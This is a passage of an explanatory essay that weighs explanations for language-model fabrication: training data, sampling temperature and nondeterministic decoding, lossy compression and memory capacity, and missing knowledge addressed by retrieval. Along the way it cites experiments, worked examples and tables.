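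One attraction of filtering, higher test scores, can be misleading. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, found that ordinary pretraining data contain questions from the tests that developers use to compare models. Popular quality filters, including those behind the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM datasets, probably increase the share of these questions. A developer might therefore think filtering had made a model more knowledgeable when the model had only seen more of the answers. *Gaperon* questions the incentives behind "high-quality" data for this reason.

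Synthetic text, which one model writes to train another, also has a mixed record. Microsoft's phi-1, a small programming model from 2023, learned partly from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Microsoft designed it to perform well at a small size, so it provides little evidence about fabrication. Synthetic text can also make fabrication worse. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the original training sentences, as developers do when they train one model on another's output. An automatic detector flagged 41 likely hallucinations in the original translations, 120 in translations by the model trained without added noise, and 688 in translations by the model trained on the same English sentences repeatedly paired with thousands of unrelated German ones.

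Licensing is the most expensive of these remedies and the hardest to connect with fabrication. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 mentions licensed data but gives no reason for buying it, and withholds details of the dataset, citing competition and safety. The company signed agreements with the Associated Press in July 2023 and with the German publisher Axel Springer that December, the same month *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement. A licence protects a company from such lawsuits, and the Axel Springer agreement also let ChatGPT show summaries of current articles, with links. Either benefit could justify the cost even if models never fabricated. News archives are probably more accurate than the average web page, but that alone doesn't show that anyone bought them to reduce fabrication.

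Suppose a laboratory paid to remove false statements from text that was otherwise well written, useful and legally safe. That would be better evidence that blaming false data affects which fixes are funded, because the work would have few other benefits.

### False statements that no document contains

False training data can explain why a model consistently repeats a myth, and mismatched training pairs can explain why it habitually adds details. But a model can invent a birthday without either. If no training document gives the date, the model has no false date to copy, and removing errors from other documents won't supply the true one. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when training text contains falsehoods, but they also proved that pretraining produces errors even from error-free text.

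Accurate text can also mislead a model because of how often each fact or phrasing appears. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a false continuation can become more probable than the right one when the correct fact is rare or when people word it inconsistently. Cleaning the data doesn't help with this unless it also changes how often each fact appears.

Researchers can check this explanation in a particular case by searching the training text for the false statement. If it appears there often, the model may well have copied it. Its absence rules out copying, but the data may still be partly at fault. A system trained on BBC summaries can learn that summaries contain names and titles missing from the article, and so produce "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" even if no BBC journalist wrote that phrase.

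## Is random word choice to blame?

A model can learn a fact from accurate text and still get it wrong, because decoding may randomly select the wrong word. This explanation suggests lowering the temperature, which is cheaper than any other fix for fabrication.

### What a lower temperature does

Temperature sampling raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them all to sum to 1, so T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Software therefore implements T = 0 as greedy decoding, which means always picking the most likely token.

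Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares these to 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their sum, which gives the wrong answer a probability of 31 per cent. The table compares this with two less favourable cases.

| Probabilities the model computed | Errors at T = 1 | Errors at T = 0.5 | Errors at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 0.6, wrong answer 0.4 | 40% | 31% | 0% |
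| Right answer 0.4, wrong answer 0.6 | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Three wrong dates: 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100%, always the same date |

A lower temperature helps only if the right answer was already the most likely one. If a wrong answer was slightly more likely, lowering the temperature makes the error more frequent. If the model has no information about a date, a lower temperature only makes it produce the same false date more consistently.

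For a well-calibrated model, greedy decoding should still be right more often on average. If the model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two answers on many questions, the more probable answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Sampling at T = 1 picks that answer only 60 per cent of the time, so it is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of cases. With a 99 to 1 split the difference is about one percentage point, so temperature should hardly matter for a model that is nearly certain of most answers.

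Random word choice is more likely to cause an error in a long text than in a short one. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a wrong name or number at each of 200 points in a biography, the chance of at least one such error is 87 per cent. Later words also build on earlier ones, so one wrong draw can lead to several false sentences.

### What the experiments found

The best evidence for blaming random word choice comes from older models without post-training. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had five models continue a set of sentences and checked the names they produced against Wikipedia. They compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, in this case 90 per cent. With nucleus sampling, 33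 per cent of the largest model's names did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, compared with 21 per cent with greedy decoding.

The greedy text was often useless, though. After a sentence about shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer, the model repeated one statistic about American diagnoses until it ran out of space. Text that repeats one claim has few chances to add a false one, so the comparison probably makes greedy decoding look better than it is. Model size also made a bigger difference than decoding did. With nucleus sampling, the smallest model's error rate was 64 per cent.

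Post-trained models seem much less sensitive to temperature. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten attempts at each. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, no model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. The result was the same for GPT-3.5 with five ways of prompting and on an exam of 1,000 questions. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

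Two of the ten subjects in the longer exam did show significant differences. At T = 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a problem right every time or wrong every time, while at higher temperatures its answers to the same problem were mixed. The average stayed about the same, as we'd expect if gains at T = 0 on some problems roughly balanced losses on others. But multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options, which leaves the model little room to invent anything, so the study is only weak evidence about fabrication.

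Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, dispute Renze and Guven's conclusion. They asked five models short factual questions without multiple-choice options, and accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2. Some smaller models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy. This shows that randomness can turn a known answer into an error, but not how often a lower temperature would help in ordinary use, because they kept only questions that each model had answered correctly at T = 0. Accuracy could only fall from there, and the test left out questions that a model got wrong at T = 0 but might have answered correctly with random sampling. Part of the decline also came at temperatures above 1, where Renze and Guven had found a collapse too.

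A more recent experiment avoids both problems. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Models had to answer in their own words, without documents, and give every version they knew. The researchers ran four open models at T = 0 and T = 1, with everything else the same. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. The share of failures, meaning replies that contained a wrong answer or no correct one, was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower at T = 0 in three models and 0.9 points higher in the fourth. These failures include abstentions, so the figures are not pure fabrication rates, but they make a large effect of temperature on fabrication unlikely.

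Temperature also matters little when the model has documents to work from. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on documents generated from an invented database. Some questions were about people or things that were not in the database, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, argues against the common advice to set the temperature to zero. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent, but a higher temperature gave the least fabrication in 53 per cent.

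The second figure is weaker than it sounds, because Roig tested three higher temperatures and counted a win for any of them. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 would be best in about a quarter of combinations, but it was best in 47 per cent. Changing the temperature also had only a small effect, far smaller than choosing a different model would have. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, the typical gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was around two points, whereas the lowest fabrication rate that each model achieved ranged from 1 to 78 per cent.

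Roig's better argument against T = 0 is that it can trap a model in an endless loop. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it. With documents of about 128,000 tokens, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14 per cent of its responses at T = 0 and 2 per cent at T = 1.

Other experiments also mostly found a small effect. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 1, although one small model, Falcon-7B, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents and detected slightly fewer errors at higher temperatures, but the results varied too much from case to case for the difference to be meaningful.

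### Too random or not random enough

Recent surveys attribute hallucination to both high and low temperatures. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, list high temperatures as a cause of unfactual text and overly greedy decoding as a cause of repetitive text, which they also class as hallucination. Lamba and colleagues attribute confident errors to greedy decoding and low temperatures. In their example, a model writing a lawyer's biography picks "doctor" as the most likely occupation and then invents a matching medical career.

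The two accounts are compatible, since a high temperature can replace a right answer that was the most likely one, and a low temperature can lock in a wrong answer. But the biography example isn't really an argument against greedy decoding, because a model that picked "doctor" at random would build on it in the same way. The underlying fault is that the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong occupation, which changing the temperature can't correct.

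### Advice to turn the temperature down

Despite this evidence, low temperature became standard advice for factual work. Renze and Guven found that prompting guides recommended it for tasks that need accuracy, and higher settings for stories and poems. The guides rarely cited evidence, and Renze and Guven described the choice of temperature as largely guesswork. OpenAI, for example, changed its default from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1.0 for GPT-4 without explaining either figure. Renze and Guven also recommended T = 0 for problem-solving, but their reason was that it makes results easier to reproduce.

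Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, still recommend low temperature settings for factual stability. They illustrate the danger of high ones with an imagined answer about the capital of France: "Paris, though some consider Lyon a cultural capital." The extra clause is unnecessary but hardly a fabrication. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, accepts that lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but does not treat this as a way to reduce hallucination, because it cannot supply missing knowledge or correct wrong associations.

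The advice is a limited example of an explanation shaping which fixes are tried. People who give it often say that random word choice causes fabrication, and the advice does change how developers configure their products. But the change takes so little effort that it is weak evidence that anyone believes the explanation.

Some users can no longer follow the advice. Chatbot apps generally have no temperature control, and OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 even for outside developers when it released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. However, Pan and colleagues report using T = 0 in 2026 for models they reached through companies' programming interfaces. Their closed models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least some leading systems apparently still accepted the setting.

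Pan and colleagues ran open models at the recommended settings, which were a temperature of 1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. These recommendations cover all kinds of tasks, but they suggest that developers do not consider a low temperature essential for accuracy.

### Decoding methods that favour facts

Other researchers tried to control randomness more precisely. Lee and colleagues thought nucleus sampling caused errors because it allowed the same amount of randomness at every step. A sentence can begin in many acceptable ways, but once it has reached "was born in", few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore narrows the choice as a sentence goes on:

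pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p the starting total, λ the rate at which the total shrinks and ω its lower limit. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024), which uses the method for comparison, sets p and λ to 0.9 and ω to 0.7. The first token then comes from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. That share falls to 81 per cent for the second token, about 73 per cent for the third and 70 per cent for the rest, then returns to 90 per cent when a new sentence starts.

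The decoding method, together with extra training on Wikipedia, reduced the largest model's error rate from 33 to 14.5 per cent. The training accounts for part of that improvement, so the result doesn't show what the decoding method would achieve alone. It is still one of the clearer cases of an explanation shaping a fix, because the researchers identified a cause, measured it and designed a remedy for it.

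Later methods change the probabilities of words instead of only limiting which words can be sampled. DoLa, from 2023, compares the predictions of a model's later layers with those of an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown between them, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. The 2024 dialogue method computes probabilities with and without a supplied document, and relies on the document when the model's confidence is low. By this point, the explanation for fabrication has shifted from random word choice to missing knowledge.

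### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but it often doesn't. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

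Differences in a language model's arithmetic are usually tiny, but they can change which word it picks when two are almost tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with a probability of 0.500 or "butter" with 0.499. A small change in the arithmetic can put "butter" ahead, and the rest of the recipe may then change too.

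According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that the order of addition varies mainly because the load on the server changes. Many engineers had assumed the main cause was that parallel processors finish their work at different times. To save time, a server processes several users' prompts together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, and therefore the order of addition, so one person's answer can change because more people are using the service.

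These differences can affect test results. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between supposedly identical runs. They propose measuring the leftover randomness as a "background temperature", the temperature setting at which a perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the real one does at T = 0.

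To remedy this, Thinking Machines rewrote the main calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs before this change and one after it. It also reports that full repeatability adds about 34 per cent to the running time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

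The purposes of this engineering include finding bugs, comparing models fairly and making reinforcement learning reproducible, and it would be worth doing even if models never stated anything false. It should not be counted as spending on reducing fabrication, because an assistant whose answers are repeatable can still give everyone the same false birthday.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that repeatable output is harmful because a single fixed answer hides the model's uncertainty. This is a good objection to relying on one answer at T = 0, but a less convincing one to repeatable arithmetic, since software can reproduce a series of random draws exactly from the same seed.

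Randomness can even be useful. In the example of the three wrong dates, ten requests at T = 1 would probably return a mixture of dates. This disagreement reveals the model's uncertainty, which Farquhar and colleagues' detector measures. However, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that raising the temperature to vary the answers more does not consistently improve detection.

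## Is lossy compression to blame?

The compression explanation is that a model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer about something in its training text because its parameters had no room to keep the detail. Random word choice cannot explain this kind of error. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang popularized the compression idea in his February 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web".

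### The photocopier and the JPEG

Chiang's essay drew on a real fault in Xerox photocopiers. The computer scientist David Kriesel describes how the fault was discovered in July 2013 in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. A copy of a construction plan looked sharp but contained wrong numbers. It gave the area of one room as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room beside it as 14.

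To save space, the machine's software cut each page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, stored one patch from each group and used it for all the others. If it grouped a 6 with an 8, the copy could show a crisp 8 in both places. Kriesel explains that a lossless version of the method also stores the differences between each original patch and its replacement, so it can reproduce the page exactly. Xerox seems to have left out that step.

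Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", after the format that shrinks photographs by discarding detail. Pixel Envy's *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web* reproduces the passage in which he described hallucinations as compression artefacts, like the false numbers a photocopier had printed. In a passage quoted by the blogger Althouse (2023), Chiang pointed out that blurry printouts would have warned people not to trust them. ChatGPT's output doesn't look blurred either, because the chatbot fills in what it has lost with grammatical sentences.

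### Concentrated orange juice

A week later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) that JPEG was the wrong kind of compression to compare ChatGPT to. A JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, but ChatGPT doesn't have to recreate a particular Wikipedia article, since many other articles would explain the subject equally well. Fortnow compared training to making orange juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and the chatbot later adds new randomness to produce similar writing.

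He made this more exact with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces a text x. Suppose a program p describes a set of m acceptable texts, one of which is x. For a good choice of p,

K(x) ≈ |p| + log₂ m

where |p| is the program's length in bits. An article might need 100,000 bits in total, of which 20,000 describe what any good article on the subject is like and 80,000 pick out this one. A chatbot needs only the first 20,000.

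This works well for wording but less well for facts. Nothing else in a biography implies the person's birthday, so a program that keeps only the regularities will accept a biography with any birthday. To reject false dates, the program must contain the true one, which makes it longer. Fortnow accepted that real systems fall short of his ideal and make mistakes. A reader replied that Chiang's "original picture" was the knowledge in the text, not its exact words. On that reading the two accounts are similar, because in both a fabrication is a random detail that replaces a lost one.

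### Why predicting text amounts to compressing it

The link between language models and compression is more than an analogy. A method called arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts text into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The last interval is as wide as the probability of the whole text, and any number inside it identifies the text. A likely text leaves a wide interval, which a short number can pick out:

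length in bits ≈ −log₂ p(text)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the probabilities multiply to 1/64 and the code needs about 6 bits. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) states that, in general, the expected length is at most 2 bits more than the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p. Pretraining reduces cross-entropy, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better.

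Language models are very good at compression. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that they can compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, or about 11 per cent of its size, while the common program gzip needs 2.58 bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, even compressed patches of photographs to 43 per cent of their size, compared with 59 per cent for the image format PNG.

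This kind of compression loses nothing, however, because the decompressor has both the model and the code, which supplies whatever the model could not predict. If the model gives a birthday a probability of 1/365, the code contains the 8.5 bits that identify the right day. A chatbot has no such code, so when it picks a token at random, the effect is the same as feeding random bits to the decompressor. The sentence is fluent, but the date is arbitrary. The Xerox machines made a similar error when they kept the stand-ins and left out the corrections.

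The loss that Chiang described therefore comes from relying on the parameters alone for details, and a model has few parameters compared with the amount of text it is trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Meta model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### How many facts fit in a model?

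In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured models' capacity using up to 20 million short biographies of invented people. Each biography used predetermined sentence patterns to give a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. These details contained about 47.6 bits of information per person, excluding the name. They trained models of many sizes on these texts alone and used each model's prediction errors to calculate how much it had learned.

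When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. With 100 appearances, the maximum fell to about 1 bit. At the higher rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. No part of such a sequence helps predict the rest, so a model can only memorise it. As they added sequences, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

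The two figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. In a random sequence, every token counts as information. In the biographies, only the names and attributes count, although the model also has to learn the sentences around them and connect each attribute to the right person. Morris and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a method based on quantisation, which means storing parameters with fewer bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li used that only as a later check. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a figure lower than both, about 0.8 bits per parameter, in a similar experiment with random data, so capacity is not the same for every model and task.

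A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365) to store. The table shows how large a model would need to be to store a billion birthdays and nothing else.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 2.4 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | 2 | 4.3 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | 1 | 8.5 billion |
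| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random data | 0.8 | 10.6 billion |

The model would also need to store whose birthdays they were. If there were a trillion possible full names and a billion of them belonged to real people, Allen-Zhu and Li's formula would give about 10 more bits per person, or another 5 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

These totals are small beside the largest current models, some of which have more than a trillion parameters. A shortage of space could still be part of the explanation, because models use the space for other things too and most facts appear rarely in training. Useless text can also make a model store fewer useful facts, even when none of that text is false. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven out of eight training tokens were worthless text and each useful fact appeared 100 times. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell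 to a twentieth of what it was without the worthless text. When the useful text was marked with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, capacity fell only by half.

### Which errors should we expect?

A model with too little memory could lose some facts and indicate that they are missing, become slightly less confident about everything, or output some falsehoods with as much confidence as the facts. Lossy compression can produce any of these results, but only the third resembles fabrication. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) criticize earlier compression explanations for predicting that errors will happen but not what form they will take. They prove a theorem about which kind of error uses memory most efficiently.

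Their model judges claims instead of writing sentences. It is given a vast number of plausible claims, of which a tiny fraction are facts. These are chosen at random, so one fact is no help in identifying another. The training data are perfect, and any claim that is not among the known facts counts as false, so the model never has to guess about facts it has not seen. It assigns each claim a confidence x between 0 and 1. The penalty is −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is not, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

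Let μ_K be the distribution of confidence over facts and μ_N the distribution over false claims. When facts are extremely rare, the memory needed for each fact is the smallest value of

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂ [μ_K(x) / μ_N(x)]

that keeps the average penalties within given limits. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when facts and falsehoods receive the same spread of scores and grows as the model separates them.

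Guo and Li then work out which distributions achieve this minimum. All facts receive the same high confidence. Most false claims receive zero confidence, but a fraction q receive the same confidence as the facts. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so a model with b bits per fact will treat one false claim in 2ᵇ as true.

One of their experiments used 10,000 valid 13-digit identity numbers out of 10 trillion possible ones. Storing that list exactly would take about 31 bits per valid number. According to the theorem, a model with only 10 bits per valid number would do best to accept all 10,000 and also one in 1,024 of the invalid numbers, or nearly 10 billion.

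Ordinary software can do much the same with fingerprints. It uses each valid number to calculate a place in memory and stores a 10-bit fingerprint there. To check another number, it looks in the corresponding place and compares fingerprints. Every valid number passes, and one invented number in 1,024 also passes by chance. Almost every possible number is invalid, so the software saves memory by treating numbers as invalid by default and storing fingerprints only for the valid ones.

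When a model gives some falsehoods the same confidence score as facts, telling it to abstain below a threshold does not help, because any threshold that lets the facts through also lets those falsehoods through. A developer who requires yes-or-no judgements can make the model accept fewer falsehoods by having it reject more facts. But as the number of possible claims grows without limit, accepting no falsehoods requires either unlimited memory or a model that rejects everything.

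Guo and Li tested this on small models that learned 15,145 random strings of letters. Some false strings did receive the same high confidence as the true ones, and the models' scores implied only about 12 per cent more memory than the theoretical minimum. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, on the identity numbers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, the results were 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum. Fine-tuning stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits for each parameter it could change, compared with 2 bits in the small models. This suggests that counting parameters can greatly overstate the memory available for a particular set of facts.

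The theorem is the best argument that limited memory leads to confident errors and not just to ignorance, but it describes a much simpler task than a chatbot's. Guo and Li train their models on labelled false claims, which ordinary pretraining does not supply. The models also only judge a given claim, whereas a chatbot has to choose what to write. And the result covers only facts without a pattern, so it explains little about mistakes in reasoning or popular myths.

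### Larger models

If parameters are short of space, the obvious remedy is to add more of them. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how much this helps, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity on topics such as the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points.

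Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found no detectable improvement over time among models of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning. The compression explanation predicts this, since better training can teach a model to reason more efficiently but cannot reduce the space needed to store an arbitrary date. Li's method of choosing questions may exaggerate the effect of size, because it removed those that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, but this does not obviously explain the lack of improvement over time.

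Li also describes asking successive models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from the 2023 contest. In this case, the earlier model had learned about the subject but fabricated details that it had lost or never learned.

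OpenAI presented scale as a remedy when it released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company wrote that more computing power and data, along with changes to the architecture and training method, had given the model broader knowledge and led to "reduced hallucinations". Its evidence came from the SimpleQA test. The last column is the total minus right and wrong answers.

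| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% |

Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 gave 24 percentage points more correct answers and 25 points fewer wrong ones. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from greater knowledge. When GPT-4.5 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 99 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for o1.

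The contrast is clearer on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an accuracy of 78 per cent and a hallucination rate of 19 per cent for GPT-4.5. The accuracy of o1 was much lower, at 55 per cent, but its hallucination rate was almost the same, at 20 per cent. If both measures are shares of all questions, o1 gave no answer to about a quarter of them and GPT-4.5 to about 3 per cent.

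A shortage of memory cannot explain that difference. It explains fairly well why a model cannot answer some questions about rare and arbitrary facts, but whether the model then guesses or abstains must depend on something else, most likely post-training. Larger models can answer more of these questions, but Li's results suggest that the number they cannot answer falls slowly. GPT-4.5 was already so expensive to run that OpenAI was considering whether to keep offering it to outside developers.

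### Did the essay change anything?

Chiang's analogy spread quickly. Willison called it "brilliant" on the day it appeared, and *Blurred Speech*, in the newsletter NextDraft, reported that all its author's "nerd friends" were raving about it. The analogy gave people a memorable way to think about fabrication. The related question of whether a model contains a copy of its training text also matters in legal disputes over copyright and personal data.

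There is little sign that the compression explanation led laboratories to build larger models. They were already doing so when it appeared, and at most it helped to justify the practice. Researchers had published laws relating size to performance by 2020, and GPT-4.5 also improved on tests of science, mathematics and programming, so OpenAI would have had reasons to build it even if fabrication had not been a problem. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the fall in hallucinations to broader knowledge, which is close to the compression explanation, but does not mention compression or Chiang.

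The essay's other suggested remedy is to quote sources instead of paraphrasing them. Its subtitle contrasted ChatGPT's paraphrases with Google's quotes and asked which readers preferred. A quotation restores the exact details that the parameters have lost, and software can check it against the original character by character, whereas a paraphrase is much harder to check. Guo and Li's theory also supports giving a model outside documents, because the limit on its memory then matters less. But OpenAI had already trained an experimental model to quote web pages in 2021, and Microsoft announced a chatbot with links to its sources two days before the essay came out. Chiang was not mainly proposing a product. In a passage that Gustafson quotes in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, he asked whether anyone should use these models to write for the web even if they stopped fabricating. He thought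 it made sense only for repackaging what was already there.

With the photocopiers, by contrast, the fix was based on a compression explanation. After Kriesel published the fault, Xerox first advised customers to choose a higher quality setting. Kriesel then showed that the copiers produced wrong numbers at that setting too, and Xerox issued a software update that removed the matching of similar image patches. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security went further and banned the image format, JBIG2, from use in archives, although Kriesel had traced the errors to Xerox's software and not to the format, which can also store pages without loss.

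## Is missing knowledge to blame?

On the missing-knowledge explanation, models fabricate because they lack the relevant facts. A fact may be private, like the terms of a company's contract, or too new or too rare for the model to have learned it. Even a model with unlimited memory can't store a fact that never appeared in its training text, so the proposed remedy is to supply the fact when somebody asks about it.

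Missing knowledge explains some fabrication, since a model trained in 2025 cannot know the result of a 2026 election. But a missing fact, like a shortage of memory, doesn't explain why the model guesses instead of abstaining.

### How retrieval supplies a fact

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant for Apple's gross margin last quarter, and the assistant can search an archive of company reports. The software has already split each report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because the whole archive would not fit in a prompt. Splitting can separate a figure from the heading that identifies its company or quarter, so a passage can contain the right number without showing what it refers to.

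Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Vectors capture the subject of a passage better than its exact details. In VentureBeat's *From shiny object to sober reality*, the engineer Amit Verma gives the example of someone who searches a manual for "Error 221" and gets "Error 222". Similarly, a search for Apple's latest quarter could return the same quarter of the previous year.

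The software then turns the question into a vector q and looks for passages whose vectors d point in nearly the same direction. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

If each vector had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) would score 15/25, or 0.60, so the software would rank the first passage higher. The score ranks passages but doesn't measure whether any of them answers the question. If the archive has no report for the quarter, an ordinary search still returns the passage with the highest score.

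Large systems also save time by comparing the question with only some of the vectors, so they can miss the best passage. *Introducing pg_pinecone* (Daddala and Mahanna, 2026) describes a search of this kind over a million vectors of 768 numbers each, which took 1.3 milliseconds when it found 95 per cent of the true nearest vectors and 2.3 milliseconds when it found 99 per cent. It also explains that some systems find the nearest passages before removing those outside the user's filter, such as another customer's records. A narrow filter can then remove most of the results and leave out the answer.

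Finally, the software adds the best passages to the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer by predicting tokens as usual. The passages make the right answer more likely, but nothing forces the model to use them. It can misread a passage, mix figures from two passages, or repeat what it learned in training instead.

These failures compound. If the search finds the right passage for 90 per cent of questions, and the model uses it correctly 95 per cent of the time, about 86 per cent of the answers rest on the right evidence. For the other questions, the result users see depends largely on whether the model responds that it has no answer.

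Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them at Facebook, named the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in 2020. They connected a language model to a vector index of Wikipedia and mentioned hallucination as one weakness of models that rely on their parameters alone. In one test, they asked the model who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between the 2016 and 2018 versions of Wikipedia. It answered about 70 per cent correctly when the index came from the right year, and at most 12 per cent when it came from the wrong one. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the documents must have made the difference. A year later, Kurt Shuster and colleagues, also at Facebook, added retrieval to chatbots, and human judges found that the chatbots invented facts much less often.

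### The Pinecone investment

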